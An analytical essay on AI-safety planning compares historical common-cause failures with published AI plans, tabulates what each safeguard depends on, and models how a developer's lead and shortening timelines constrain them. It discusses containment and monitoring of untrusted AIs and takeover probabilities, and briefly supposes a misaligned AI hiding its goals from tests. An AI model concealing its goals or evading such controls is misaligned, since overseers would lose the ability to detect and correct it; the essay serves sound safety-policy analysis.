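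The Young Plan let Germany postpone part of its payments in hard times. That suited a bad year in Germany alone, but in 1931 its creditors and lenders were in trouble too. Barry Eichengreen argues in *Golden Fetters* (1992) that the gold standard, a safeguard against inflation, spread the damage. To keep their promise to pay in gold, central banks had to raise interest rates or hold back help from failing banks when their economies needed the opposite. Countries that abandoned gold early generally recovered sooner.

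Many historians doubt that the slump can explain all of this. Advisers to President Hindenburg were already planning a government without the Social Democrats before the coalition fell. The economic historian Knut Borchardt argued that the German economy was unhealthy before 1929, with wages rising faster than productivity, though others dispute his figures. The reparations settlement had already collapsed once, in 1923, when French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, and Brüning wanted to be rid of it in any case. At Geneva, France wanted security guarantees before it would disarm and Germany wanted equal treatment, a quarrel older than the slump. Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 had further weakened faith in international agreements.

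Some direct evidence links the slump to German politics. In *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (2022), Doerr, Gissler, Peydró and Voth compared German cities by their exposure to Danatbank, a large bank that failed in July 1931. The Nazi vote rose more in the exposed cities, especially those with a long history of antisemitism. The bank's head was Jewish, and Nazi propaganda had singled him out. So the same economic shock had different political effects depending on how antisemitic a city already was.

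The United States had a slump about as deep as Germany's, and Britain and Sweden had very high unemployment, yet all three kept their elected governments. The Depression therefore better explains why so many settlements broke within four years of one another than why each one broke. Of the three cases, this one has the weakest evidence for a single cause, but it is probably the closest to a transition plan, whose layers also include treaties and public consent.

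### What did the survivors have in common?

The number of layers doesn't explain which safeguards survived. Generator 6B was one of 13, and it survived because it didn't depend on the things the others lost in the flood. Onagawa and the top slices of the original mortgage pools were fully exposed to the shock but had a wide margin against it. The elected governments of Britain and the United States are harder to classify. They were much older than Germany's, and their opponents mostly wanted a different government rather than a different constitution, which may have given them a kind of margin.

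Luck also played a part. Unit 6 was on higher ground, but not as a precaution against a 14-meter wave. If the ground at Onagawa had sunk 2 meters instead of one, the plant there might have had a disaster like Fukushima's.

The main limit of the comparison is that these cases are famous because the safeguards failed. Shocks that safeguards absorb get little study. Ryu and Meshkati remark that few people, even in Japan, know of Onagawa. Between 2000 and 2002, the fall in American technology shares wiped out trillions of dollars, many times the eventual losses on mortgage securities, yet the banking system held. Hindsight adds to the problem, because almost any group of safeguards has something in common, and investigators know where to look for it after a disaster.

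The three cases show how one shock can defeat several safeguards, but not how often this happens. The 2011 tsunami gives the closest thing to a fair count, because it struck every plant on that coast, whether or not it was ready. Okamoto counts 14 reactors at four plants in its path. All four plants faced waves higher than their designs had assumed, and three of the 14 reactors suffered core damage, all of them at Fukushima Daiichi.

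## What layers do published plans contain, and what does each depend on?

Investigators worked out what the generators at Fukushima Daiichi had in common only after the flood. AI planners can look for shared dependencies earlier by listing the safeguards in each published plan and what each one needs to work. The most detailed plan is Plan A, which the AI 2040 scenario of July 2026 recommends.

### AI 2040's Plan A and its alternatives

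Plan A starts from a deal in which the United States and China forbid an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems do the work of improving AI systems. Slower progress would continue. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote the scenario, described its four principles in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. The principles are to buy time, make AI research public, spread advanced AI among many companies and countries, and make progress reversible in case the deal collapses.

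The deal needs verification because neither side would trust the other. Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing but speaks only for himself, explains the steps in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories can make. They would trace existing chips through customer records and move them into licensed data centers that the other side's auditors could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project running on the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

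Under what Kokotajlo calls total research transparency, companies would publish logs of everything they do in the data centers where they train models, while customers' conversations would stay private. Rival companies, academics and foreign governments could read the logs and raise the alarm, and each country would regulate its own companies. Publishing the methods would also help other companies catch up.

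Reversibility applies to computing power built after the deal. One option is chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival country. The other is to put American data centers in Mongolia, next to China, and Chinese ones in Canada, next to the United States. If the deal collapsed, each side could seize the other's data centers, and the owner would presumably wreck the chips before leaving.

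In the mid-2030s, development would pause at AI about as good as the best human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs would then work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend. Because these AIs might not be trustworthy, they would stay in guarded data centers. Outside connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights would take decades, guards would search people for USB drives, and AIs from other companies and countries would monitor everything these AIs did. Alexander says these measures would not contain a true superintelligence, so the plan postpones superintelligence until researchers have solved alignment, which happens around 2040 in the scenario.

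Kokotajlo presents principles rather than layers, but some of the measures back others up. The guarded data centers matter if alignment fails, and the destroyable chips matter if the deal with China fails. But Alexander calls the joint regime with China the linchpin, and most of the other measures would exist only because of it.

The scenario also describes four alternatives that a president might choose in 2028 or 2029. In Plan D, the default, companies race as fast as they can. In Plan C, the government regulates them, but only as much as it can without letting China win, which means a delay of a few months. Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI. Plan S stops the creation of new AI systems and leaves the existing ones running. In the scenario's versions of B, C and D, the United States and China negotiate, but the talks fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance.

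### Greenblatt's five levels of political will

Nine months earlier, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had used the same letters for different plans, ordered by how much political will each would take (*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, 2025). His Plan A needs strong international cooperation and allows about ten years for safety work. In Plan B the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months for safety work. In Plan D a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power. In Plan E almost nobody is trying, and the most useful work is to build political will. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E, and concluded that most effort should go into C and D.

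These plans are fallbacks rather than layers, because only one applies at a time. Political will determines which one. An event that destroyed political will could remove both international cooperation and the government's extra years, leaving only what a company is willing to do on its own.

### Deterrence, a halt and the companies' own plans

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Under their form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that tries to dominate through AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, strikes on data centers. They think this can be stable if states agree on clear steps of escalation, build data centers far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside. Nonproliferation means tracking advanced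 chips and guarding model weights to keep both from terrorists. Competitiveness includes making chips at home, since a conflict could cut off the supply from Taiwan.

The three parts of this plan provide little backup for one another. Deterrence restrains superpowers, while nonproliferation is mainly for terrorists, so a nonproliferation measure like chip tracking would do little to stop a superpower that no longer feared sabotage.

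The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants the world to stop working toward artificial superintelligence instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the amount of computation used to train a model and verify the cap by tracking chips. Better algorithms and hardware will let people train dangerous models with less computation, so the draft also restricts research in some sensitive areas, according to MIRI's *Summary*. The research restrictions back up the cap by covering a route that it misses. But both depend on the same signatories, and MIRI thinks the halt might have to last for decades.

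Of these plans, Google DeepMind's April 2025 plan is the most explicit about layers. It has two lines of defense against misaligned AI: training the model to be aligned, and using monitoring and access controls to limit the damage if that training fails. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions the plan depends on and argues that the plan fails if any one of them is false. If each condition were 90 percent likely to hold and they were independent, there would be only a 43 percent chance that all eight held. Shared causes would help here, though, because the plan needs every condition to hold. If the conditions always held or failed together, the chance that all eight held would be 90 percent.

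Anthropic's alignment plan rests partly on its view that existing training methods can adequately align early AGI (AI able to do most intellectual work that people do), at least in ideal circumstances. If they can't, Anthropic would need the deep breakthroughs it expects to do without. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China in AI, and calls chips the most important ingredient. Plan A would deliberately let Chinese companies catch up with the frontier, so no government could fully follow both.

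### What does each safeguard need?

In the table, "stated" means someone who wrote or worked on the plan describes the dependence. "Inferred" means the dependence follows from how the safeguard works. A dash means no strong direct dependence. The lead column includes a lead over secret projects.

| Safeguard | Enough time | A lead | Working US–China relations | Chips made in Taiwan | Trustworthy AI | Lab cooperation | Public attention |
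|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown agreement, AI 2040 | Stated | Stated | Stated | – | – | – | Stated |
| Chip tracking and inspection, AI 2040 and MIRI | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | – | Inferred | – |
| Public research and national regulators, AI 2040 | Stated | – | Stated | – | Inferred | Stated | Stated |
| Destroyable computing power, AI 2040 | Inferred | – | Stated | Inferred | – | – | – |
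| Guarded data centers and AI monitors, AI 2040 | Stated | – | Stated | – | Stated | Inferred | – |
| Alignment research by AIs, AI 2040 | Stated | – | – | – | Stated | Inferred | – |
| Halt to training and research, MIRI | Stated | Inferred | Stated | Inferred | – | – | Inferred |
| Threat of sabotage, *Superintelligence Strategy* | Inferred | – | Stated | – | – | – | – |
| Security of chips and weights, *Superintelligence Strategy* | Inferred | Inferred | – | Inferred | – | Inferred | – |
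| Safety work during a lead, Greenblatt's Plan C | Stated | Stated | – | Inferred | Stated | Stated | – |
| Small safety team, Greenblatt's Plan D | Inferred | – | – | – | Stated | Stated | – |

All eleven safeguards need time. Seven need working US–China relations, and seven need the labs to cooperate. These totals count weak and strong needs equally, and splitting or combining rows would change them.

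The time column covers several delays. Alexander says the devices for monitoring data centers would take one to two years to get ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, gives a less optimistic estimate, that verifying data centers appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One scheme it describes would need special hardware in data centers and a new data center that both sides had checked. Negotiations also have to start early enough. In the AI Futures Project's war games, the United States and China quite often agree to shut AI down, but usually after a superintelligent AI has already gone rogue. Alignment takes longer still. Kokotajlo thinks three months is nowhere near enough, and that even a decade probably wouldn't be if humans did all the research. Recent forecasts of faster AI progress leave less time for all of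 these steps.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, argues that five years of work on the right kind of AI, with plenty of help from AI researchers, could reduce risk more than ten years of waiting at a low level of AI ability.

Plans also get their time from different sources. Plan A and MIRI's treaty get it from an agreement with China, while Greenblatt's Plan C gets it from a company's lead. Plan A also depends partly on a lead. Kokotajlo expects China to want a deal once its leaders realize they can't catch up, and the plan can work despite some hidden chips only because the open projects would be far ahead of any secret one.

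Working relations between the United States and China don't have to be friendly. Kokotajlo's model is the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly while the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project. Goodwill wouldn't be enough if smugglers had brought so many chips into China that its government didn't know where they were, because China then couldn't prove that it was keeping the agreement. Destroyable computing power requires relations good enough for the two sides to install it, but it has to work after those relations have collapsed.

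Lab cooperation is the least certain of the three crowded columns, since four of its seven entries are inferred and a determined government can compel companies. Compulsion has limits, though, because research transparency would make companies give up trade secrets, and *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* predicts that some will resist. A reader of the AI Futures Project announcement asked why the scenario never considers a government takeover of the AI companies, which he thought politically attractive. A takeover would remove the need for cooperation, but it would also concentrate the power that Plan A tries to spread.

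### Is the bargain with China the weak point?

Plan A needs its agreement to last about ten years. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports a co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or degrading significantly over that period. Its author gives around a 20 percent chance that a secret project overtakes the deal or is on track to do so. Arms control history offers some support for worrying more about breakdown than about secret projects. Alexander notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons held for decades before Russia's war in Ukraine undermined them, but the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. He concludes that the two countries should finish the work that requires the deal within a decade or two.

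Some critics doubt that the bargain would be made in good faith. The scenario gives a secret Chinese project less than a 10 percent chance of success and concludes that it wouldn't be worth trying. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog objected that signing and cheating would benefit China even if the secret project failed, because the deal would still slow America down. The reader didn't mention that the deal would slow China too, by putting nearly all of its chips under inspection. But the incentive is real, since a country that expects to lose a race gains from anything that slows the leader.

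Tom Davidson, who raised the problem of a broken deal leading to a faster race, also questions whether the threat to destroy computing power is credible. A country that has suffered a nuclear attack has little left to lose by retaliating, but one that destroys its rival's data centers can expect to lose its own and much of its economy, so the rival may bet that it won't. Kokotajlo replies that these losses are deliberate, because they stop countries from using the threat in trade disputes. He argues that countries would still act if the danger were frightening enough, and that if it weren't, the world would at least have had several years of slower, more open progress.

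That reply assumes that governments can tell how dangerous a project is. Kokotajlo's greatest worry about the plan is that regulators will approve something unsafe, and he accepts that the power to destroy data centers helps much less if governments systematically underestimate the danger. The regulators and the threat of destruction therefore both depend on judging the danger correctly, which the table leaves out. A convincing but mistaken argument that a new AI was safe could disable both.

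Davidson would rather ban new data centers and let algorithms improve, so that a broken deal would leave less spare computing power for a race. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but prefers to let computing power grow, because a country can destroy chips but can't uninvent an algorithm, and because safer kinds of AI may need more computing power. The choice depends partly on whether it is more likely that governments would really destroy their data centers or that new algorithms would break the methods for keeping AI under control.

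### What if governments carry out only part of Plan A?

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a 95 percent chance of a great future if governments carry out the full plan well for ten years. The chance drops to 50 percent for a ten-year slowdown that uses only strict limits on computing power, with no exceptions for safety research, and to 20 percent with no slowdown. A partial plan is therefore probably better than nothing, but the paper doesn't treat it as reliably better, because a badly managed pause could use up political will and the leader's advantage. Kokotajlo, who doesn't assume the plan is carried out well, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if something like Plan A happens.

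Research transparency may be one of the most important parts of Plan A, and it is the part governments are most likely to drop. thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expects public discussion to concentrate on slowing down, making a deal with China, monitoring computing power, being able to destroy it, and how fast everything would still feel. Research transparency isn't on his list, but *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as the main way the countries would decide what to regulate. In one recent war game, the players limited computing power without requiring transparency, and Kokotajlo counts that game among the failures. A single game is weak evidence, but it fits the concern that inspectors who can only count chips won't know which research to stop.

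Transparency also weakens another safeguard, because a secret project can read the published research. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that under full transparency, such a project could use 38 percent of the progress made by the open ones. It estimates 7 percent if governments isolated researchers and auditors and let almost nothing out, but then the outside world would learn almost none of what it needed to judge safety. A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement wanted to punish researchers who spread new ideas, because an efficient enough algorithm could make superhuman AI possible on modest hardware, and controlling large data centers would then be pointless. One of the scenario's authors replied that such a ban would make it harder for the public to assess the risks, but didn't rule it out.

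Kokotajlo would now have the United States regulate its own companies first and approach China if it raced ahead. He changed his mind after Richard Ngo, another critic, argued that domestic issues might drive AI policy more than rivalry does. This persuaded Kokotajlo that the scenario was too quick to assume that the United States can't regulate AI until China does the same. One of his tentative ideas is to make companies use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 percent for research and training, down from perhaps half. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent, and would slow China too, because Chinese developers copy so much from American ones. This rule would need no treaty or foreign inspectors, so it could survive a breakdown in relations with China, but it would depend more on political will in Washington.

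## Why do so many safeguards depend on the leader's lead?

Most safeguards slow down the developer that adopts them, and a developer with a lead can slow down without falling behind. A developer that is six months ahead can spend four months repairing a fault and still be in front, but one that is two weeks ahead would probably lose its place, so it may put off the repair. Safeguards that look separate in a plan can therefore all depend on, and use up, the same lead time.

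### What does a lead pay for?

Most obviously, a lead gives developers time to pause. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that developers will probably need to halt and reassess several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training with a different design. Each halt might be short, but the delays add up. He doubts that quick repairs would be enough, because a capable AI with the wrong goals might hide them from developers' tests until it no longer needed to.

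A lead also gives developers time to test a model before they release it. In its May 2026 paper on competition with China, Anthropic warns that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. The paper reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. This difference in practice between countries is weak evidence that close competition causes companies to skip tests, since Chinese and American labs also differ in funding and face different laws.

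Security protects a developer's lead, because a rival that stole its model weights could catch up almost immediately. But security also takes engineers and computing power that could go into the next model, so a developer that falls behind may cut back on it and risk falling further behind.

Developers also use up a lead when they refuse unsafe shortcuts. Kokotajlo calls the extra money, computing power or time needed to build AI safely a safety tax, and compares it to the price of seat belts and airbags. Unlike a pause, the tax continues for as long as the developer uses the safer method. If that method takes 25 percent longer, a year's progress takes 15 months, and the developer loses three months of its lead over any rival that takes the shortcut.

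Finally, a lead helps in negotiations. Anthropic thinks the United States is most likely to have productive talks with China about AI safety when it has a large advantage. Plan A relies on the same advantage to persuade China to negotiate.

But the deal uses up some of the advantage that made it possible. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog described Plan A as the United States giving up some of its lead so that the world would have several years for alignment research, knowing that China would cheat in small ways and eventually leave. If the deal then collapsed, the United States could not count on having the same lead for a pause of its own.

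### How one number can decide four safeguards

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the leader's lead is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 months. Repairing a fault takes 2 months, testing takes 3, avoiding shortcuts costs 4 and hardening security takes 6. Each safeguard fails if the lead is shorter than the time it needs. Someone who treated the four failures as independent would multiply their chances:

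P(all four fail) = 2/12 × 3/12 × 4/12 × 6/12 = 0.007

That is 0.7 percent. But there is only one lead, and if it is too short for the 2-month repair, it is too short for everything else as well:

P(all four fail) = P(lead is under 2 months) = 2/12 = 0.17

The real probability that all four fail is 17 percent, 24 times as high. It equals the chance that the least demanding safeguard fails, which is the highest joint failure probability that these four individual chances allow. A fifth safeguard that needed five months wouldn't reduce it, because that safeguard would fail whenever the least demanding one did. A fifth that needed only one month would halve it.

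The shared lead helps if a plan needs all four safeguards to work. They all hold whenever the lead is at least 6 months, which happens half the time. Independent safeguards with the same individual chances would all hold only 21 percent of the time. But the shared lead gives this advantage only if each safeguard can use the whole lead. A month spent on repairs can't also be spent on testing unless the developer can do both at once. Done one after another, the four safeguards need 15 months, which is more than the longest possible lead.

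| Lead | Chance | Safeguards that hold if each can use the whole lead | Safeguards that hold if each month counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 months | 17% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 months | 8% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 to 4 months | 8% | 2 | 1 |
| 4 to 5 months | 8% | 3 | 1 |
| 5 to 6 months | 8% | 3 | 2 |
| 6 to 9 months | 25% | 4 | 2 |
| 9 to 12 months | 25% | 4 | 3 |

The last column assumes that the developer works through the safeguards from quickest to slowest. If it started with the 6-month security project, it would finish none of them in half the cases. It has to choose the order without knowing how long its lead will last.

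In practice, more of this work can overlap. Security engineers can work while other staff test the model, so the true requirement is probably between 6 and 15 months. Unfinished safety work can also help, and four months of a six-month security project should make theft somewhat harder. Work that a developer finishes before it has a dangerous model doesn't use up the lead in the same way, which is a good reason to start the long projects early.

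### How long are the leads?

In Greenblatt's Plan C, a company has only its own lead of two to nine months. If each month can be used for only one safeguard, a two-month lead would be enough for one of the four safeguards in the example, and a nine-month lead would be enough for three.

That range is an assumption about the future, and measurements of current leads are rough. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Epoch measured the time between an American model reaching a given score on an index of many benchmarks and the first Chinese model matching it. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about three months behind the best models of any kind. This short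 gap limits what testing before release can achieve, because people who want to misuse a capability may soon find it in a model with no restrictions.

In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic estimated that American systems were "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones, though it called such estimates necessarily uncertain. It said the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they enforced their limits on chip exports and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models (training on their outputs to copy their abilities). Anthropic based this on a much larger advantage in computing power. It cited one analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and another estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much as China's AI sector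 if Washington tightened its restrictions. A lead in chips is harder to lose than a lead in models, but it doesn't translate directly into a number of months.

A company's ability to pause alone depends on its lead over its nearest competitor in any country, which none of these figures measures. If one American company is seven months ahead of China but two weeks ahead of another American company, it can pause alone for only two weeks before losing its lead. It can use the rest of its lead over China only if the second company pauses too, through an agreement or because the government requires it. Released models are also an imperfect guide, since companies may have better unreleased ones.

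A pause by all the frontier developers avoids this problem because nobody's lead gets shorter. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a plan for an imaginary AI company called Magma, includes a coordinated pause of more than about four months among the outcomes Magma should plan for. But such a pause depends on the developers' willingness to cooperate and their ability to check on one another.

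### Anthropic's promise to pause if it has a lead

Anthropic's own rules now include this dependence on a lead. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, committed it to reducing the risks from its models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped that approach. The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

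Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

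Anthropic's commitments don't require it to delay in a close race where at least one rival is careless, although a rival's carelessness would make the world more dangerous. A competitor's sudden advance could therefore cancel Anthropic's duty to pause just as it shortened the time for testing and security.

The policy doesn't specify how many months make a lead significant, and Anthropic judges for itself whether it has one. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies. Clear evidence about competitors' unreleased models is hard to get, so Anthropic could have a lead and still not meet its own condition for using it.

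The condition may matter soon. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, a model can count as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It can also count if AI progress has doubled from its fastest sustained pace without much AI help, with automated research plausibly a major reason and further acceleration likely. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace had very roughly doubled is close to the second test, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic has met it, because METR's baseline may differ from the policy's.

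There are reasonable arguments for the change. One justification, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the AI governance research organization GovAI, is that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, since admitting it could trigger very expensive measures or even a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise its commitments, and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. On his account, the promise to pause always depended partly on rivals, and the new wording makes that clearer.

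Since April, Anthropic has also said that it would strongly consider pausing in circumstances that the commitments don't cover. This is an intention rather than a promise, but it means that losing the lead wouldn't automatically rule out a pause. Other parts of the policy don't depend on a lead and could survive its loss. Anthropic says it will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and it plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems. These measures are better at revealing a danger than at stopping it.

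### Can a lead be too long?

A longer lead can leave more time for safety, but Kokotajlo doesn't think it is always better. He thinks it would be terrible if a few chief executives, or one president, controlled vast numbers of AIs far more capable than anything the public could use. Plan A therefore lets other companies and countries catch up. The United States and China set a shared ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it at the same time and rate. No developer needs a lead to test carefully, because the others have to wait too.

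Anthropic's case for a long lead depends heavily on who holds it. Anthropic fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use the most advanced AI for repression and military advantage, and it wants democracies to be strong enough to negotiate on favorable terms. Kokotajlo's worry also applies within a democracy, since a long national lead might be the lead of one or two American companies. Someone could share both concerns and want democracies to lead without any single company leading, although export controls alone wouldn't produce that.

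A long lead may also provoke the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose as a deterrent. Astral Codex Ten illustrates how quickly a rival's fear of being dominated could become reasonable. If the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years. A rival that saw this coming would have a reason to act while it still could. The worked example treats the lead as a matter of chance, but other states respond to it. Lengthening the lead would give the safeguards more time but might also make a hostile shock more likely. It isn't clear that any lead would be both long enough for the safety work and short enough not to alarm a rival.

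Part of the disagreement disappears if the safeguards take little time. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that the most discussed American safety bills, such as California's SB53 and New York's RAISE Act, focus on a few requirements. One is that the largest companies disclose their model specification, the document that sets out what their models should and shouldn't do. Publishing a document uses up very little of a lead, so legislators can require it without having to give up the lead over China. Long pauses and defenses against a hostile state's hackers use up much more. In the worked example, a safeguard that needed one month did more than one that needed five, but only because each was assumed to be enough to prevent the harm by itself, which a disclosure rule probably isn't.

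## What happens to the safeguards if timelines suddenly shorten?

All the safeguards need time, so if timelines suddenly shorten, several of them could be unfinished when dangerous AI arrives. A developer's lead doesn't help much, because the leader and its rivals lose the same amount of time.

### How far did the forecasts move in November 2026?

Until November, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thought a superhuman AI researcher would most likely arrive around 2030. According to thezvi, his median forecast is now 2027. His co-authors also expect it in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

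Lifland and colleagues were influenced most by METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace. They used it to calculate that help from AI already makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. That is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario the group published in 2025, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They then used six methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

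| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Run the group's full model, keeping only futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each gain in AI ability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, if better software alone can keep progress accelerating | Sometime in 2027 |
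| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

Research taste is skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. The February date is a median, so half of the futures the group kept have a superhuman AI researcher by then. The median moves later if the group keeps only futures that also match a much smaller speed-up in May 2026, because progress accelerates less steeply in those futures.

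The update's methods roughly agree, but several of them use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures. If that evidence is wrong, several of the dates are wrong together. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than agreement among six independent forecasts would be.

Lifland and colleagues wrote the update quickly and warn that the modeling may contain errors, though they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They could not firmly explain why their earlier model had missed the speed-up. Even the version with the shortest timelines had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up this large by November.

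The group's forecasts have moved in both directions within a year. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, partly because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they raised to about 75 percent in July. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Less than three months later, they moved the date by years. Planners should expect it to move again, perhaps to a later date.

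### Are the new forecasts right?

Other close observers expect very fast progress. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is less sure about 2027, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028.

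Naam makes the most detailed case against the short forecasts in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He estimates that, at work inside the companies, AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised OpenAI's figure to account for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates of task length based on benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

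That 33-fold gap could mean only a delay of about 20 months, or five doublings, if task lengths double every four months. More importantly, Naam reports that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. If that continues, the delay will keep getting longer, but four months of data from one company is limited evidence.

METR and Naam could both be right about the present. AI can speed up research a great deal even if it completes only short tasks on its own, as long as people divide up the work and check the results. A superhuman AI researcher would have to work without those people, and Naam's data are better evidence of how far away that is. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the recent acceleration. If they are right, less of the acceleration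 comes from AI improving AI, and there is less reason to expect each advance to speed up the next.

Panels of forecasters have tended to expect slower progress, but their recent record is poor. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with the last 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd, while the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. This is a good reason not to rely on a consensus that expects slow progress, but it doesn't show that 2027 is right, because the trends behind this progress may not continue until AI can replace researchers.

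The evidence also built up more gradually than the forecasts changed. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5. METR dates the faster pace from October 2025. If that is right, anyone who waited for forecasters to agree lost about a year in which they could have been building safeguards.

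### How long does each safeguard take to build?

Plan A's schedule, which allows for superintelligence in 2030, would be too slow if a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027. Astral Codex Ten places the deal in the late 2020s, so negotiators might not have finished, or even started, by then.

The table shows when each safeguard would be ready if work started in December 2026. The times for laws and treaties come from past examples, and the others are estimates.

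| Safeguard | Time needed | Ready by |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow agreement without inspections, like the 1963 nuclear test ban | About 3 months | March 2027 |
| Disclosure law, like California's SB53 | About 1 year | December 2027 |
| Equipment for monitoring data centers | 1 to 2 years | December 2027 to December 2028 |
| Treaty with inspections, like the New START nuclear treaty | About 21 months | September 2028 |
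| Security that can keep out a hostile state | Several years | 2029 or later |
| Broad law, like the European Union's AI Act | More than 4 years | 2031 |
| Alignment research with help from expert-level AIs | 5 to 10 years | 2031 to 2036 |

Only the narrow agreement would be ready by the middle of 2027. The disclosure law and, at best, the monitoring equipment would arrive at the very end of the year. The last row is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that AIs able to do this research already exist and that people can trust their work.

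Some of the examples had unusual advantages. The United States and Russia took about 21 months from opening the New START talks to bringing the treaty into force, but they had already inspected each other's missiles for years under an earlier treaty. SB53 took about a year from its introduction in January 2025, but only after California's governor had vetoed a more demanding bill. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025.

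The 1963 test ban shows that negotiators can work much faster if they leave out the difficult part. After years of stalled talks, American, British and Soviet negotiators finished it in less than two weeks. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, but not underground tests, because the two sides could not agree on inspections. A quick AI agreement would probably leave out whatever is hardest to check, which may include secret training.

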